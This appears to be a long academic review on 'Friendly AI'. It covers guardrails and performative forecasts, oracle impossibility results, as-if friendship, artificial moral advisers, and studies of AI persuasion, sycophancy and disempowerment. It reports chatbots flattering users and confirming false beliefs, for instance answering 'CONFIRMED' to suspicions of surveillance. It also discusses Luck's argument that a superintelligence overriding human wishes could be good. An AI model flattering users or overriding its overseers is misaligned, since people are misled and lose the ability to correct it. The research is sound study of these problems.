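Sometimes any forecast the system publishes would be wrong. Suppose the government will rescue a bank if the forecast chance of a run is 50 per cent or more. The rescue would cut the chance of a run to 5 per cent, and without it the chance would be 70 per cent. The Scaffold can then look for the forecast with the smallest error, which is just below 50 per cent and about 20 percentage points too low. But that forecast would not bring about the rescue that depositors need. A person who cared about the depositors might prefer to publish 50 per cent, even though it would be 45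 points too high.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that a system report a set of probabilities instead of a single one when several answers are self-consistent. A network predicts what would happen after each possible report, and a fixed search procedure then finds one standard set to report. Training rewards the network only for accuracy, provided that no training signal passes back through the search's choice. A guardrail using the same approach could refer an action to a person, as well as allow or block it, depending on the highest probability of harm in the set. Reporting a set avoids an arbitrary choice between 0.10 and 0.98, but depositors will react to a set as well, and an alarming upper figure might be enough to start a bank run.

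Even a route planner can run into performative prediction. If it shows every driver that a side road is clear, the side road fills up. Its makers can spread the drivers over several roads, but then they are deciding who gets the quick one. A truthful forecast of each road's travel time doesn't settle who should get it, although here a bad decision delays drivers by only a few minutes.

Bengio and colleagues have therefore moved the preference out of the Predictor and into the Scaffold. This is an improvement, because an engineer can read and dispute a rule in the Scaffold, whereas a preference that emerges in a trained network may go unnoticed. But both forecasts are honest, so choosing 0.10 over 0.98 still depends on somebody's judgement that bank runs are bad.

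### Deciding what counts as harm

The guardrail depends on the same judgement. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates how much publishing an answer would raise the odds of some harm, compared with publishing nothing, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too great. Without a forecast, the odds of a run on the first bank are 1 to 19. Publishing a forecast of 0.10 makes them 1 to 9, about 2.1 times as high, and publishing 0.98 makes them 49 to 1, 931 times as high. A guardrail that allows the odds of harm to triple would release 0.10 and withhold 0.98. One that allows them only to double would withhold both. If bank runs were not on the list of harms, the guardrail would release either forecast.

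Withholding an answer can reveal information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. The game then adds an AI that knows the truth, can publish it with proof, and is designed to help the defender. If she is strong, the AI says so, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. If she is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker infers her weakness from the silence and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI is designed to help her and never says anything false.

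Depositors could reason in the same way. If a system publishes reassuring forecasts and withholds alarming ones, they will learn to treat its silence as a warning. In the game, the loss disappears if the AI can bind itself in advance to say nothing in either case. The equivalent for banks would be a rule against publishing forecasts about any individual bank. Depositors could then infer nothing from silence, but the system also couldn't give the regulator a useful warning unless the rule made an exception for her.

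### Honest advice that everyone can read

Mattsson and colleagues also proved a more general result about oracles. They consider a contest in which the defender's gain is always the attacker's loss. Working out the best strategy may be too hard for either side, so an oracle with far more computing power gives advice. It can't tell which side is asking, and both sides can read the advice. They showed that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also lets the attacker work out his.

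In almost all such games, finding a best strategy from scratch is hard, but a player who knows the other side's strategy only has to solve a set of linear equations. The proof relies on this property. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve those equations and any problem that the defender can solve. The advice helps the attacker because it is correct, so the adviser's honesty does not protect the defender.

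In a simpler game, the value of an oracle's answer depends on who else hears it. Two people each search one of two places for treasure. If only one of them picks the right place, that person gets all of it, and otherwise each gets half. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an oracle tells only one of them where the treasure is, that person's average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each gets half again.

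These contests are stylized, and much advice isn't like them. Telling everyone how to treat a burn helps the injured and gives their enemies very little. Mattsson and colleagues also found cases in which an oracle can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only some facts. But the oracle, or a person in charge of it, must know whom to help and which facts to reveal. They note that an oracle that is less helpful to attackers presupposes some success in giving AI the right values. They cite the Scientist AI as a prominent proposal for an oracle.

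Bengio and colleagues would reply that the Predictor doesn't need to make such distinctions, because the guardrail can estimate the harm from releasing an answer. That is a fair reply about the Predictor, but the guardrail needs a list of harms and a limit for each. It also has to weigh what the attacker could do with the answer against what the defender would lose without it, and a probability of harm doesn't include that loss.

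### Choosing the questions

A Predictor also answers only what somebody asks. The violinist whose hospital software left out hearing loss would still have chosen the wrong drug with an honest Predictor if her doctor had asked it only which drug gave her the better chance of survival. Its answer would have been correct but would not have mentioned hearing loss.

Her doctor could ask something broader, such as whether she would object to the treatment if she knew all its effects. A good Predictor might answer this without caring about her. This is probably the most promising feature of the approach, because an AI could supply the detailed knowledge of human values that Yudkowsky considered essential without having to act on those values itself.

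Bengio and colleagues don't claim, though, that the Predictor would discover what is right. It would treat "torture is wrong" as something that people have said, and their guarantees apply only to statements that are definitely true or false. It can estimate how many people would call an outcome harmful, but someone else has to decide whether their opinion should settle the matter. The doctor's question also assumes that the violinist's informed objection ought to count, and, as with the better-informed Fred, her answer could depend on how she was informed. An honest Predictor could predict what she would choose in each case, but the doctor would still have to decide which of those choices should count.

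## Friendliness as a way of treating the person who is advised

An honest Predictor could tell a doctor what the violinist would probably choose, but not how the doctor ought to treat her. Some philosophers and engineers start from the question of treatment. They use "friendly" in nearly its everyday sense and ask how a machine that talks with or assists people should treat them. Most have present-day or near-future systems in mind.

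### As-if friendship

The philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson set out a detailed account of this kind in 2020. They open with CIMON, a talking robot meant to keep astronauts company on the International Space Station. In a 2018 demonstration, the German astronaut Gerst asked it to play his favourite song and then couldn't get it to stop the music. CIMON accused him of being mean and asked, "Don't you like it here with me?" An improved version, CIMON-2, arrived at the station in December 2019.

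Fröding and Peterson distinguish being friendly from being a friend. The staff of a favourite coffee shop are friendly to their customers without being their friends. A friend has further duties, such as confronting the other person about their drinking or sometimes putting that person's good first. For Fröding and Peterson, a person or a machine is friendly if it mimics enough aspects of real friendship. They think real friendship requires reciprocity, which near-future AI can't offer, so they call the machine's version as-if friendship. They want users to know they are talking to a machine and to feel no friendship for it, so as-if friendship doesn't depend on an illusion.

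They took their model from Aristotle, who described friendships of mutual admiration, mutual pleasure and mutual advantage. A machine can't take part in the first kind, but it can imitate features of the other two. In their example of a friendship of mutual advantage, Ana, a piano teacher, gives free lessons to Dr Mona, who lets Ana jump the queue at the emergency room. Some scholars of Aristotle deny that this is friendship, while others think it can include real goodwill.

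Fröding and Peterson's main complaint was that many assistants behave like slaves, doing whatever the user says. They thought this was bad for the user, but not for the assistant, which in their view has no moral standing. People acquire virtues such as patience and generosity by practising them, and an assistant that accepts any treatment gives its user no practice. Bad habits may also spread. Someone used to abusing chat programs may abuse an airline's representative because he mistakes her for one. Fröding and Peterson admitted that this argument rests on empirical assumptions, and they supported it mainly by comparison with violent films and video games.

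They wanted designers to replace these "slave AIs" with two friendly kinds. A utility AI behaves as if it were promoting the common good. On a rainy morning it might nudge a driver towards the bus by showing him the timetable, the money he would save and the benefit to the environment. A social AI behaves as if it were the user's friend. If a user often lies on social media, it points out the lies, explains what is wrong with them and offers scenarios for practising doing better.

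The account is inconsistent about how far a friendly machine may go. Fröding and Peterson first wrote that it need not confront an addict, since only a real friend has that duty, but later expected a social AI to contradict and reprimand its user when necessary. They also described a friendly AI as only making suggestions, yet their social AI might block the dishonest post and would stop a drunk driver even if this caused a light injury. (This is one reason they rejected the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure anyone.) A machine that blocks posts and restrains drivers is no longer purely an adviser, because it acts on the world.

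### Training by example

Fröding and Peterson proposed "virtue alignment" as an improvement on value alignment, the attempt to give an AI the right values. People would choose examples of virtuous behaviour in advance, and developers would train the system to imitate them. Nobody would need a complete list of values or a formula for balancing them.

This is a sensible way to avoid the short lists that Yudkowsky warned against, and it suits machines that learn from examples. But it doesn't make the question of values unnecessary, as they claimed. Suppose the examples include a friend who comforts a frightened patient and a friend who tells a patient an unwelcome truth. The violinist is frightened and hasn't been told about the hearing loss, so her case resembles both. Whoever decides which resemblance counts is making a judgement about values. Peterson had earlier proposed measuring resemblances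 in a "moral space" with several dimensions, but somebody must still choose the dimensions.

The AI safety essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a different argument for virtue. It holds that much of the safety that comes from an AI's motivations will depend on the AI refusing to go rogue when it has the chance, and less on it sharing people's long-term aims. Such refusal is something like a virtue, so the argument supports Fröding and Peterson's hope that good conduct can partly substitute for shared goals. However, this virtue need not be especially human, and a machine could be very pleasant to interact with and still lack it.

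### Four problems with friendly machines

In 2021 Oliver Li replied in the same journal that Fröding and Peterson had neglected the people who would use friendly machines. He did not object to the machines as such.

His first problem is that users already have settled characters. A servile robot is unlikely to make a decent astronaut vicious, and a polite one won't reform a bully. The bully may even behave worse, since he knows that a machine can't mind.

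The second problem concerns children. A child who realizes that a robot has no feelings may learn that misbehaving towards it does no harm, even if the robot is friendly. Li added that children need some experience of other people's bad behaviour, within strict limits, to learn why they shouldn't copy it.

Li's third problem is the effect on the people whom the machines replace. In Sweden, he observed, buttons open the doors of most public buildings, so people rarely get the chance to hold a door for someone who needs help. He welcomed the buttons, but suspected that people who grow up with them often don't notice when someone needs help. If friendly machines took over much of the care of children and old people, far more important opportunities to practise kindness would disappear.

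The last problem is that users' beliefs about the machine affect how they respond to its advice. A loving partner can often persuade someone where a stranger using the same words would fail. If users know that a friendly AI has no emotions, its moral advice may have little effect on them.

The third problem seems the most serious, because better manners can't solve it, and a more considerate machine might even replace more people. The first problem is weaker than it looks, since Li conceded that frequent exposure to harmful behaviour can change even a settled adult, and many people now talk to a chatbot every day. The fourth depends on how users respond to machines, which has to be tested by experiment.

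In the bachelor's thesis *Exploring friendly AI interactions*, Dinglasan (2024) responds that Li's concerns arise because Fröding and Peterson's examples mostly involve one person alone with one machine. People also develop virtues in groups, so Dinglasan proposes studying friendly AI that interacts with several people or with other AIs. This partly answers the third problem, since a machine that helps a family share the care of a grandparent, instead of taking it over, gives them practice. But it is a proposal for research, and designers would have to choose to build that kind of machine.

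### How far this is from the concept of 2001

Yudkowsky's term concerned what a machine's goal system would lead it to do, at any level of intelligence, so even a brusque machine could qualify. Fröding and Peterson's term concerns how a machine of limited intelligence treats its user. A program could follow a script for as-if friendship without representing any goals. They also recommended modelling the design on human friendship, which Yudkowsky had advised against.

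Yudkowsky's example of the data-mining system shows the difference. He did not object to the company's view that such a tool shouldn't argue with the chief executive about layoffs. Fröding and Peterson would probably have called that system a slave AI and wanted it to argue. Both accounts reject the picture of a master and a slave. Yudkowsky thought it misdescribed the machine, which would have no prior desires to suppress, while Fröding and Peterson thought it corrupted the master.

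Engineers have broadened the term in other ways. In *Towards Friendly AI*, Ab Aziz (2019) applied it to systems that analyse how a person is functioning and then act to improve that person's wellbeing and performance. His definition, an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to people, is close to the original, but his subject is assistive technology. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in a review with the same main title, include research on privacy, fairness, explaining a program's decisions, and software that responds to users' emotions. They redefine Friendly AI as an effort to build systems that protect people and foster "mutual respect, understanding, and trust" between people and AI.

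"Mutual" goes beyond Fröding and Peterson, who denied that a machine could return anything. It also fits badly with much of the technology in the review. A bank's program may explain clearly why it refused a loan, and the applicant may trust the explanation, but this doesn't require the program to respect him. A definition this broad covers most of responsible computing. That may be useful for organizing a review, but a system could pass every test of privacy and fairness and still have the kind of fault in its goals that worried Yudkowsky.

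### An adviser with the user's own principles

Another group of philosophers cares more about how a machine could help its user make moral decisions than about how it behaves towards her. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) started from the observation that people often fail to meet their own standards. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of, or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. The paper proposed software that would find out and tell her.

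Their model was the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 explained moral statements in terms of how such an observer would react to them. Firth's observer knows all non-moral facts and can keep them in mind at once. It is also impartial, unemotional and consistent, but otherwise like a normal person. The artificial adviser would approximate this observer, except that it would take its moral principles from the user, so its advice would always have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

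The adviser first collects the user's principles. If she has never put them into words, it asks her what she thinks is right in various situations and infers rules from her answers. It then gathers the facts that those principles make relevant, such as how a restaurant's suppliers treat their animals, and presents the options ranked by how well they meet her standards. A user who simply wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version prepared by Catholic experts.

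Such a machine would serve a psychopath as well as a saint, so Giubilini and Savulescu added moral filters. A panel of experts would limit which principles the machine accepts, and the machine would never recommend killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu conceded that it would therefore not help in the rare cases where stealing is right, for example to save someone from starvation.

Giubilini and Savulescu also expected their adviser to give advice that users dislike. It might tell a user with strict utilitarian principles to give away half of her income. She could give a third instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu counted this mutual adjustment of principles and judgements, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as a benefit. Their adviser isn't entirely neutral, however, since they hoped it would suggest other values and, ideally,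 perhaps even act as a "persuader".

Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser has a good deal in common with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, though they don't draw the comparison or cite him. Both proposals correct for ignorance and muddled thinking, so Fred, who asked for the wrong box, would get the same help from either.

But the adviser keeps the user's principles fixed until she changes them herself, whereas Yudkowsky's AI predicts how people's values would change. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* also presents the proposal as a target for an autonomous superintelligence, while the moral adviser serves one person, who can reject its advice. The adviser therefore doesn't have to decide which better-informed version of Fred should speak for him, but it largely leaves him to correct his own mistakes about values.

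Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also wanted AI to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement. They proposed combining the existing top-down and bottom-up approaches to building morality into an AI, and used the allocation of kidneys for transplant as a test case.

### An adviser that asks questions

Better advice may not make people better at deciding. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a machine modelled on Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs. The machine would hold a dialogue with users and leave the conclusion to them. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argued that AI could do more than human teachers to improve people morally, but only if it strengthened their ability to reflect and decide for themselves. He thought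 the main rival proposals, including those based on AI, failed because they disregarded personal autonomy.

This is a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu, who claimed their adviser would enhance autonomy by helping people live by their own principles. The two sides mean different things by autonomy. A person is autonomous in one sense if her actions match her principles, and in the other if she has worked out for herself what to do. A driver who follows a route planner to a town she has chosen is autonomous in the first sense, but she may never learn the way.

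*AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) draws a related distinction between AI that adds to human moral judgement and AI that replaces it, like an oracle whose moral superiority everyone is supposed to recognize. The Socratic assistant is clearly meant to add to human judgement. According to an interview in Nautilus, nobody had yet developed the assistant commercially, although some companies had approached Lara.

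A machine that asks questions still influences the answer if it always asks the same one first. "What would happen to the next patient?" and "What would happen to his children?" are both fair questions, but they lead people toward different answers. The choice of first question may influence people more than a recommendation would, because they can see a recommendation and disagree with it.

### Whether to report a colleague

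The designs differ in how they handle a hard request. Suppose a hospital pharmacist discovers that a colleague, a friend who is going through a divorce, has twice signed for safety checks he didn't carry out. Nobody has been harmed. She asks an AI whether to report him.

A social AI of Fröding and Peterson's kind would begin by recognizing that her decision is painful. It would wish her well without telling her only what she wants to hear, and if she had been making excuses for him, it would point this out. It might offer to help her rehearse a conversation with him, since Fröding and Peterson wanted such machines to help users practise. A slave AI would write whatever she asked for, including a reason for doing nothing.

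The artificial moral adviser would look up the hospital's rules, estimate the risk to patients and apply her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu don't prescribe a formula, but a weighted score is one simple way to rank the options. In this invented example, she cares about protecting patients and about loyalty, and each option gets a separate mark out of ten for each.

| Option | Protects patients | Loyalty | Total if patients count for 75% | Total if patients count for 60% |
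|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him today | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 6.2 |
| Talk to him, and report him if it happens again | 6 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Say nothing | 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The recommendation changes when the weight on patients passes two thirds. Few people know their own values that precisely, and slightly different preliminary questions could have put her weight on the other side of that threshold. The ranking is still useful, because saying nothing comes last in both columns. If she is unhappy with the top option, she has also learned something about how much loyalty means to her.

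The Socratic assistant might ask what exactly she saw, whether there could be an innocent explanation, and what she would want a colleague to do if she had skipped the checks herself, but it would give no ranking. She might end the evening with a better understanding of her duties than she could get from the table. But if he is on duty that night, the delay could seriously harm a patient, and a plain statement that the rules require her to report him at once would help her more than any question.

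### One user and everybody else

The colleague and the patients have a great deal at stake in this conversation but aren't taking part. The social AI is a friend to the pharmacist. The moral adviser considers the patients because the pharmacist cares about them, and would give them less weight if she cared less. The moral adviser's filters would stop her from killing her colleague, but perhaps not from ruining his career over a grudge. The Socratic assistant could ask about the patients, but the pharmacist would decide whether their safety counted.

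Friendship makes this conflict worse in one respect, because friends are partial. When Dr Mona lets Ana jump the queue, somebody else in the emergency room waits longer. If an AI gives every patient equally good advice about getting to the front, the queue moves no faster. Similarly, if 50 patients need a kidney transplant, only ten kidneys are available, and each patient has an excellent adviser to help argue their case, the advisers can change who gets a kidney but not how many patients do. A hospital would need a system that considers all 50 patients, and such a system couldn't be an unconditional friend to any of them.

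Yudkowsky's 2001 definition already included everybody, since a Friendly AI does what people ask only if it hurts nobody else. Fröding and Peterson's utility AI also considers other people, but the user may lose out as a result. The driver it nudges towards the bus might be happier in his car. Calling the nudge friendly hides the fact that the machine is also working for other people, and he might fairly expect it to tell him so. Giubilini and Savulescu suggested a modest compromise, in which users could share an adviser with people close to them, so that it would take account of a partner's vegetarianism when booking a restaurant. That arrangement leaves out patients and rival colleagues.

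### Whether a benevolent adviser is a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a more basic objection in 2023. He argued that even a superintelligence that wished people well would be their master, and they would be its pets. He relied on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power is never used. Power is arbitrary, on this view, if the people subject to it can't control or effectively contest it, so people ruled by a kind dictator are still unfree.

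Sparrow argued that it isn't enough for a friendly superintelligence to consult people before it acts, because citizens keep a government in check by being able to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He also used Pettit's "eyeball test", by which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He concluded that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce it.

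Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, pointed out that the same reasoning would give people grounds for hoping that God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God would also have power that nobody could check. Luck accepted that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denied that this must be bad. He imagined a decadent future humanity that plans to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one, until humanity's own AI stops the plan. On his view, that future is better than one in which the AI can't act against human wishes, and people should want "optimal" freedom, as much as is compatible with somebody intervening when intervention is right. He compared this to parents' power over their children, which it would be worse to remove.

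Luck's story shows that freedom from domination can be worth giving up, but Luck stipulates that the AI intervenes only when it should. People living under such an AI would have to trust that it does, and they could do nothing if they were wrong. Parents are a poor comparison, since courts and relatives can restrain them, and children grow up. Luck wasn't confident that a real AI would be the right kind of master.

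Neither philosopher was writing about an adviser that people may ignore. By Pettit's standard, such an adviser isn't their master merely because it knows more than they do. A route planner can recommend the motorway every day without reducing anyone's freedom to take the coast road. The pharmacist can close the program and do as she likes, and she has no reason to fear or flatter it.

But the freedom to ignore advice has to be secure, or it is no better than the pet's freedom to run around the house. If the pharmacist's hospital disciplined staff who rejected the adviser's recommendation, she would be under the hospital's power, and the adviser would be its instrument. Influence can also work without orders, and without her noticing. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten republican liberty, because they can affect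 people's thoughts and behaviour subconsciously, and the people affected have little power over them. A chatbot that learned which phrases make the pharmacist agree would be a similar case, even if it used them only for her good.

Permission to ignore an adviser could mean very little if the adviser is far more capable than its users. If it can predict how a user will react to every possible wording, it can choose the wording that leads her to the decision it favours, and she will feel that she decided freely. Sparrow's argument would then apply nearly in full. It applies to present-day chatbots mainly because the companies that run them can change the advice that millions of people receive without asking any of them.

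### What companies tell their models to do

Some companies have published how they intend to use this power. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. If a user wants help with something legal that is risky only to himself, the model may voice concern but should respect his choice. In October 2025 OpenAI added that its models should support people's ties with others and not encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

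In a new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as his immediate wishes, and warns it against both flattery and moralizing. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting his autonomy. Anthropic considers a user's dependence on Claude acceptable if he would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy not to learn how to write it, but someone who has said he wants to become a better programmer needs a different kind of help.

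The test depends on what a person would want if he thought about it more, so it resembles extrapolated volition applied to one person on a small scale. It is also close to the limit Yudkowsky set in 2004 for human helpers, who he thought should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. The programmer can say whether Claude has judged him correctly, which nobody could do for a prediction about humanity's distant wishes. But a user who depends on a chatbot for company may sincerely endorse the arrangement every time the chatbot asks, and under the constitution Claude must then judge whether he has really reflected.

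## What experiments show about AI advice and the people who take it

Experiments can partly answer whether people would endorse the effects of AI advice. Researchers have measured how much talking with an AI changes people's beliefs, intentions and charitable giving, and whether a correct answer helps the person who asked for it. Nearly all the systems they tested were chatbots, so the results apply only indirectly to route planners and to a hypothetical adviser far more capable than its users.

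Advice can harm people because the adviser aims to influence them. It can also do harm because developers rewarded the adviser for pleasing people, so it tells them what they like to hear, even if it has no further aim. And people can misunderstand a correct answer from an adviser with neither fault. These problems may all occur in one conversation, but they call for different remedies.

### Advisers under orders to persuade

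Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade people by giving them information, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a machine.

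The AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 points further than the control conversation did, and no group of humans matched them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

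The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

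The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, though this is a correlation. The restriction changed both the AI's speed and its length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show why more claims work better. Their effects may add up, or more claims may raise the chance of including one that a particular person finds convincing.

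The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

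Most of this had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers offered people a new bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

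These experiments support the view that giving advice is a way of acting on the world. The AI had no access to anyone's money, but more money went to charity because of what it wrote. The experiments give much weaker support to Yudkowsky's assumption that a superhuman machine would win even with only a text terminal, because the participants had volunteered to talk with a stranger and could give away at most £1.

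The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved but did not ask whether they endorsed the change, so it's also unclear how many of them would object to it. Someone who supports a policy after learning true facts about it may be glad of the conversation, but someone who changed his mind because of a false claim has good reason to complain.

The researchers told the models to persuade people, so the results show what these models can do when instructed, but not how often they would try to persuade anyone unprompted. Karnofsky had conceded in 2011 that a powerful tool would help its user get whatever the user wanted. An ordinary example would be a campaign manager using a persuasive chatbot, and the people at risk would be the voters, who had not asked for advice.

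### Approval as the reward

If developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly, it will learn to flatter without being told to. Similarly, rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can push it towards announcing a bank run, because the announcement can cause one. Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy".

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models a large collection of requests for advice and descriptions of doubtful conduct, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The collection included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged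 the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them. The collection also included statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of these.

Outside the Reddit posts, these percentages cover only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027 general questions. A Reddit forum can also be wrong about someone's conduct, although the researchers got similar results with other judges.

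They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how sycophancy affects the people who receive it. In two of these, participants imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that sided either with them or with the forum. In the third, 800 people had eight exchanges with a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own.

The people who talked to the agreeable chatbot were more convinced afterward that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger on those who only imagined a quarrel. When these participants wrote a message to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted a fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the agreeable one. Even so, people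 rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted their source more, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable, according to the preprint of the same research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). No group talked to a neutral chatbot, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the critical chatbot, which would have blamed even a person who had done nothing wrong. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in these real quarrels, whereas a crowd had judged the writer to be at fault in the imagined ones. The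 preprint also dates the tests of the 11 models to between March and August 2025, so they describe an older generation of AI.

Oliver Li suspects that people who know a machine has no emotions will take little notice of its moral advice. In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply about a quarrel came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far the reply changed their view of the quarrel. A warm, informal tone also made no significant difference to that view. Fröding and Peterson wanted as-if friendship to include unwelcome truths, and the result on tone suggests they were right to ask for more than a friendly manner.

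Sycophancy is the kind of influence that Karnofsky's fixed display was meant to prevent, and a chatbot can learn it without any goal about its users.

### Reliance in ordinary use

When researchers tell a chatbot how to behave, their experiment can't show how often the harm happens without such instructions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to classify the conversations in a way that protected users' privacy.

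Their definition of harm is closely related to what users would endorse. In their sense, an exchange disempowers a person to the extent that it leaves him holding false beliefs about his situation, making value judgements that aren't authentically his, or acting against his own values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless he needs it to avoid one of these outcomes. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because he has GPS isn't disempowered by this definition, so most route planners easily meet the standard.

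A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the risk of such harm. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) and of actions against the user's values in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

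These rates are low, but many people use chatbots. The researchers calculated that 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

In the worst cases, the distortion usually started with the user, and the AI rarely invented anything outright. Someone who suspected that his family or the government was watching him would ask Claude for confirmation, Claude would give it in words such as "CONFIRMED", and he would build a larger theory on the answer. Other users asked what to write to a partner or a relative, sent Claude's draft and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who acted on a false belief expressed no regret, presumably because they still held it.

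Sharma and colleagues then found that conversations with moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average only for distorted judgements and actions, where the signs of harm often included regret. Developers therefore cannot rely on users' ratings to identify people who never find out that they were misled.

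It is less certain whether training on approval makes things worse. Developers often train a second program, called a preference model, to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, generated 32 replies to each, and let a preference model pick. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies taken at random. This model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset a tendency to favor flattery but did not eliminate disempowering replies.

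In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different users may have been giving ratings.

The study covers one company's product and used another of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.5, as the classifier. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also didn't compare AI advice with advice from people. Someone who asks her sister whether her boyfriend is a narcissist may also get a confident answer, and nobody knows how often people regret acting on such answers.

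The most useful finding for the dispute about advisory systems is that users often asked for what harmed them, though they were free to ignore Claude. Karnofsky relied on a person's judgement to catch a tool's mistakes, but people who want to hear that they are right are a poor check on a system that agrees with them.

### Correct answers that fail to help

An adviser can also be well informed and free of flattery and still do little good. In a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models working alone did far better on medical cases than members of the public who used them for advice. Those people did no better than others who consulted whatever source they liked.

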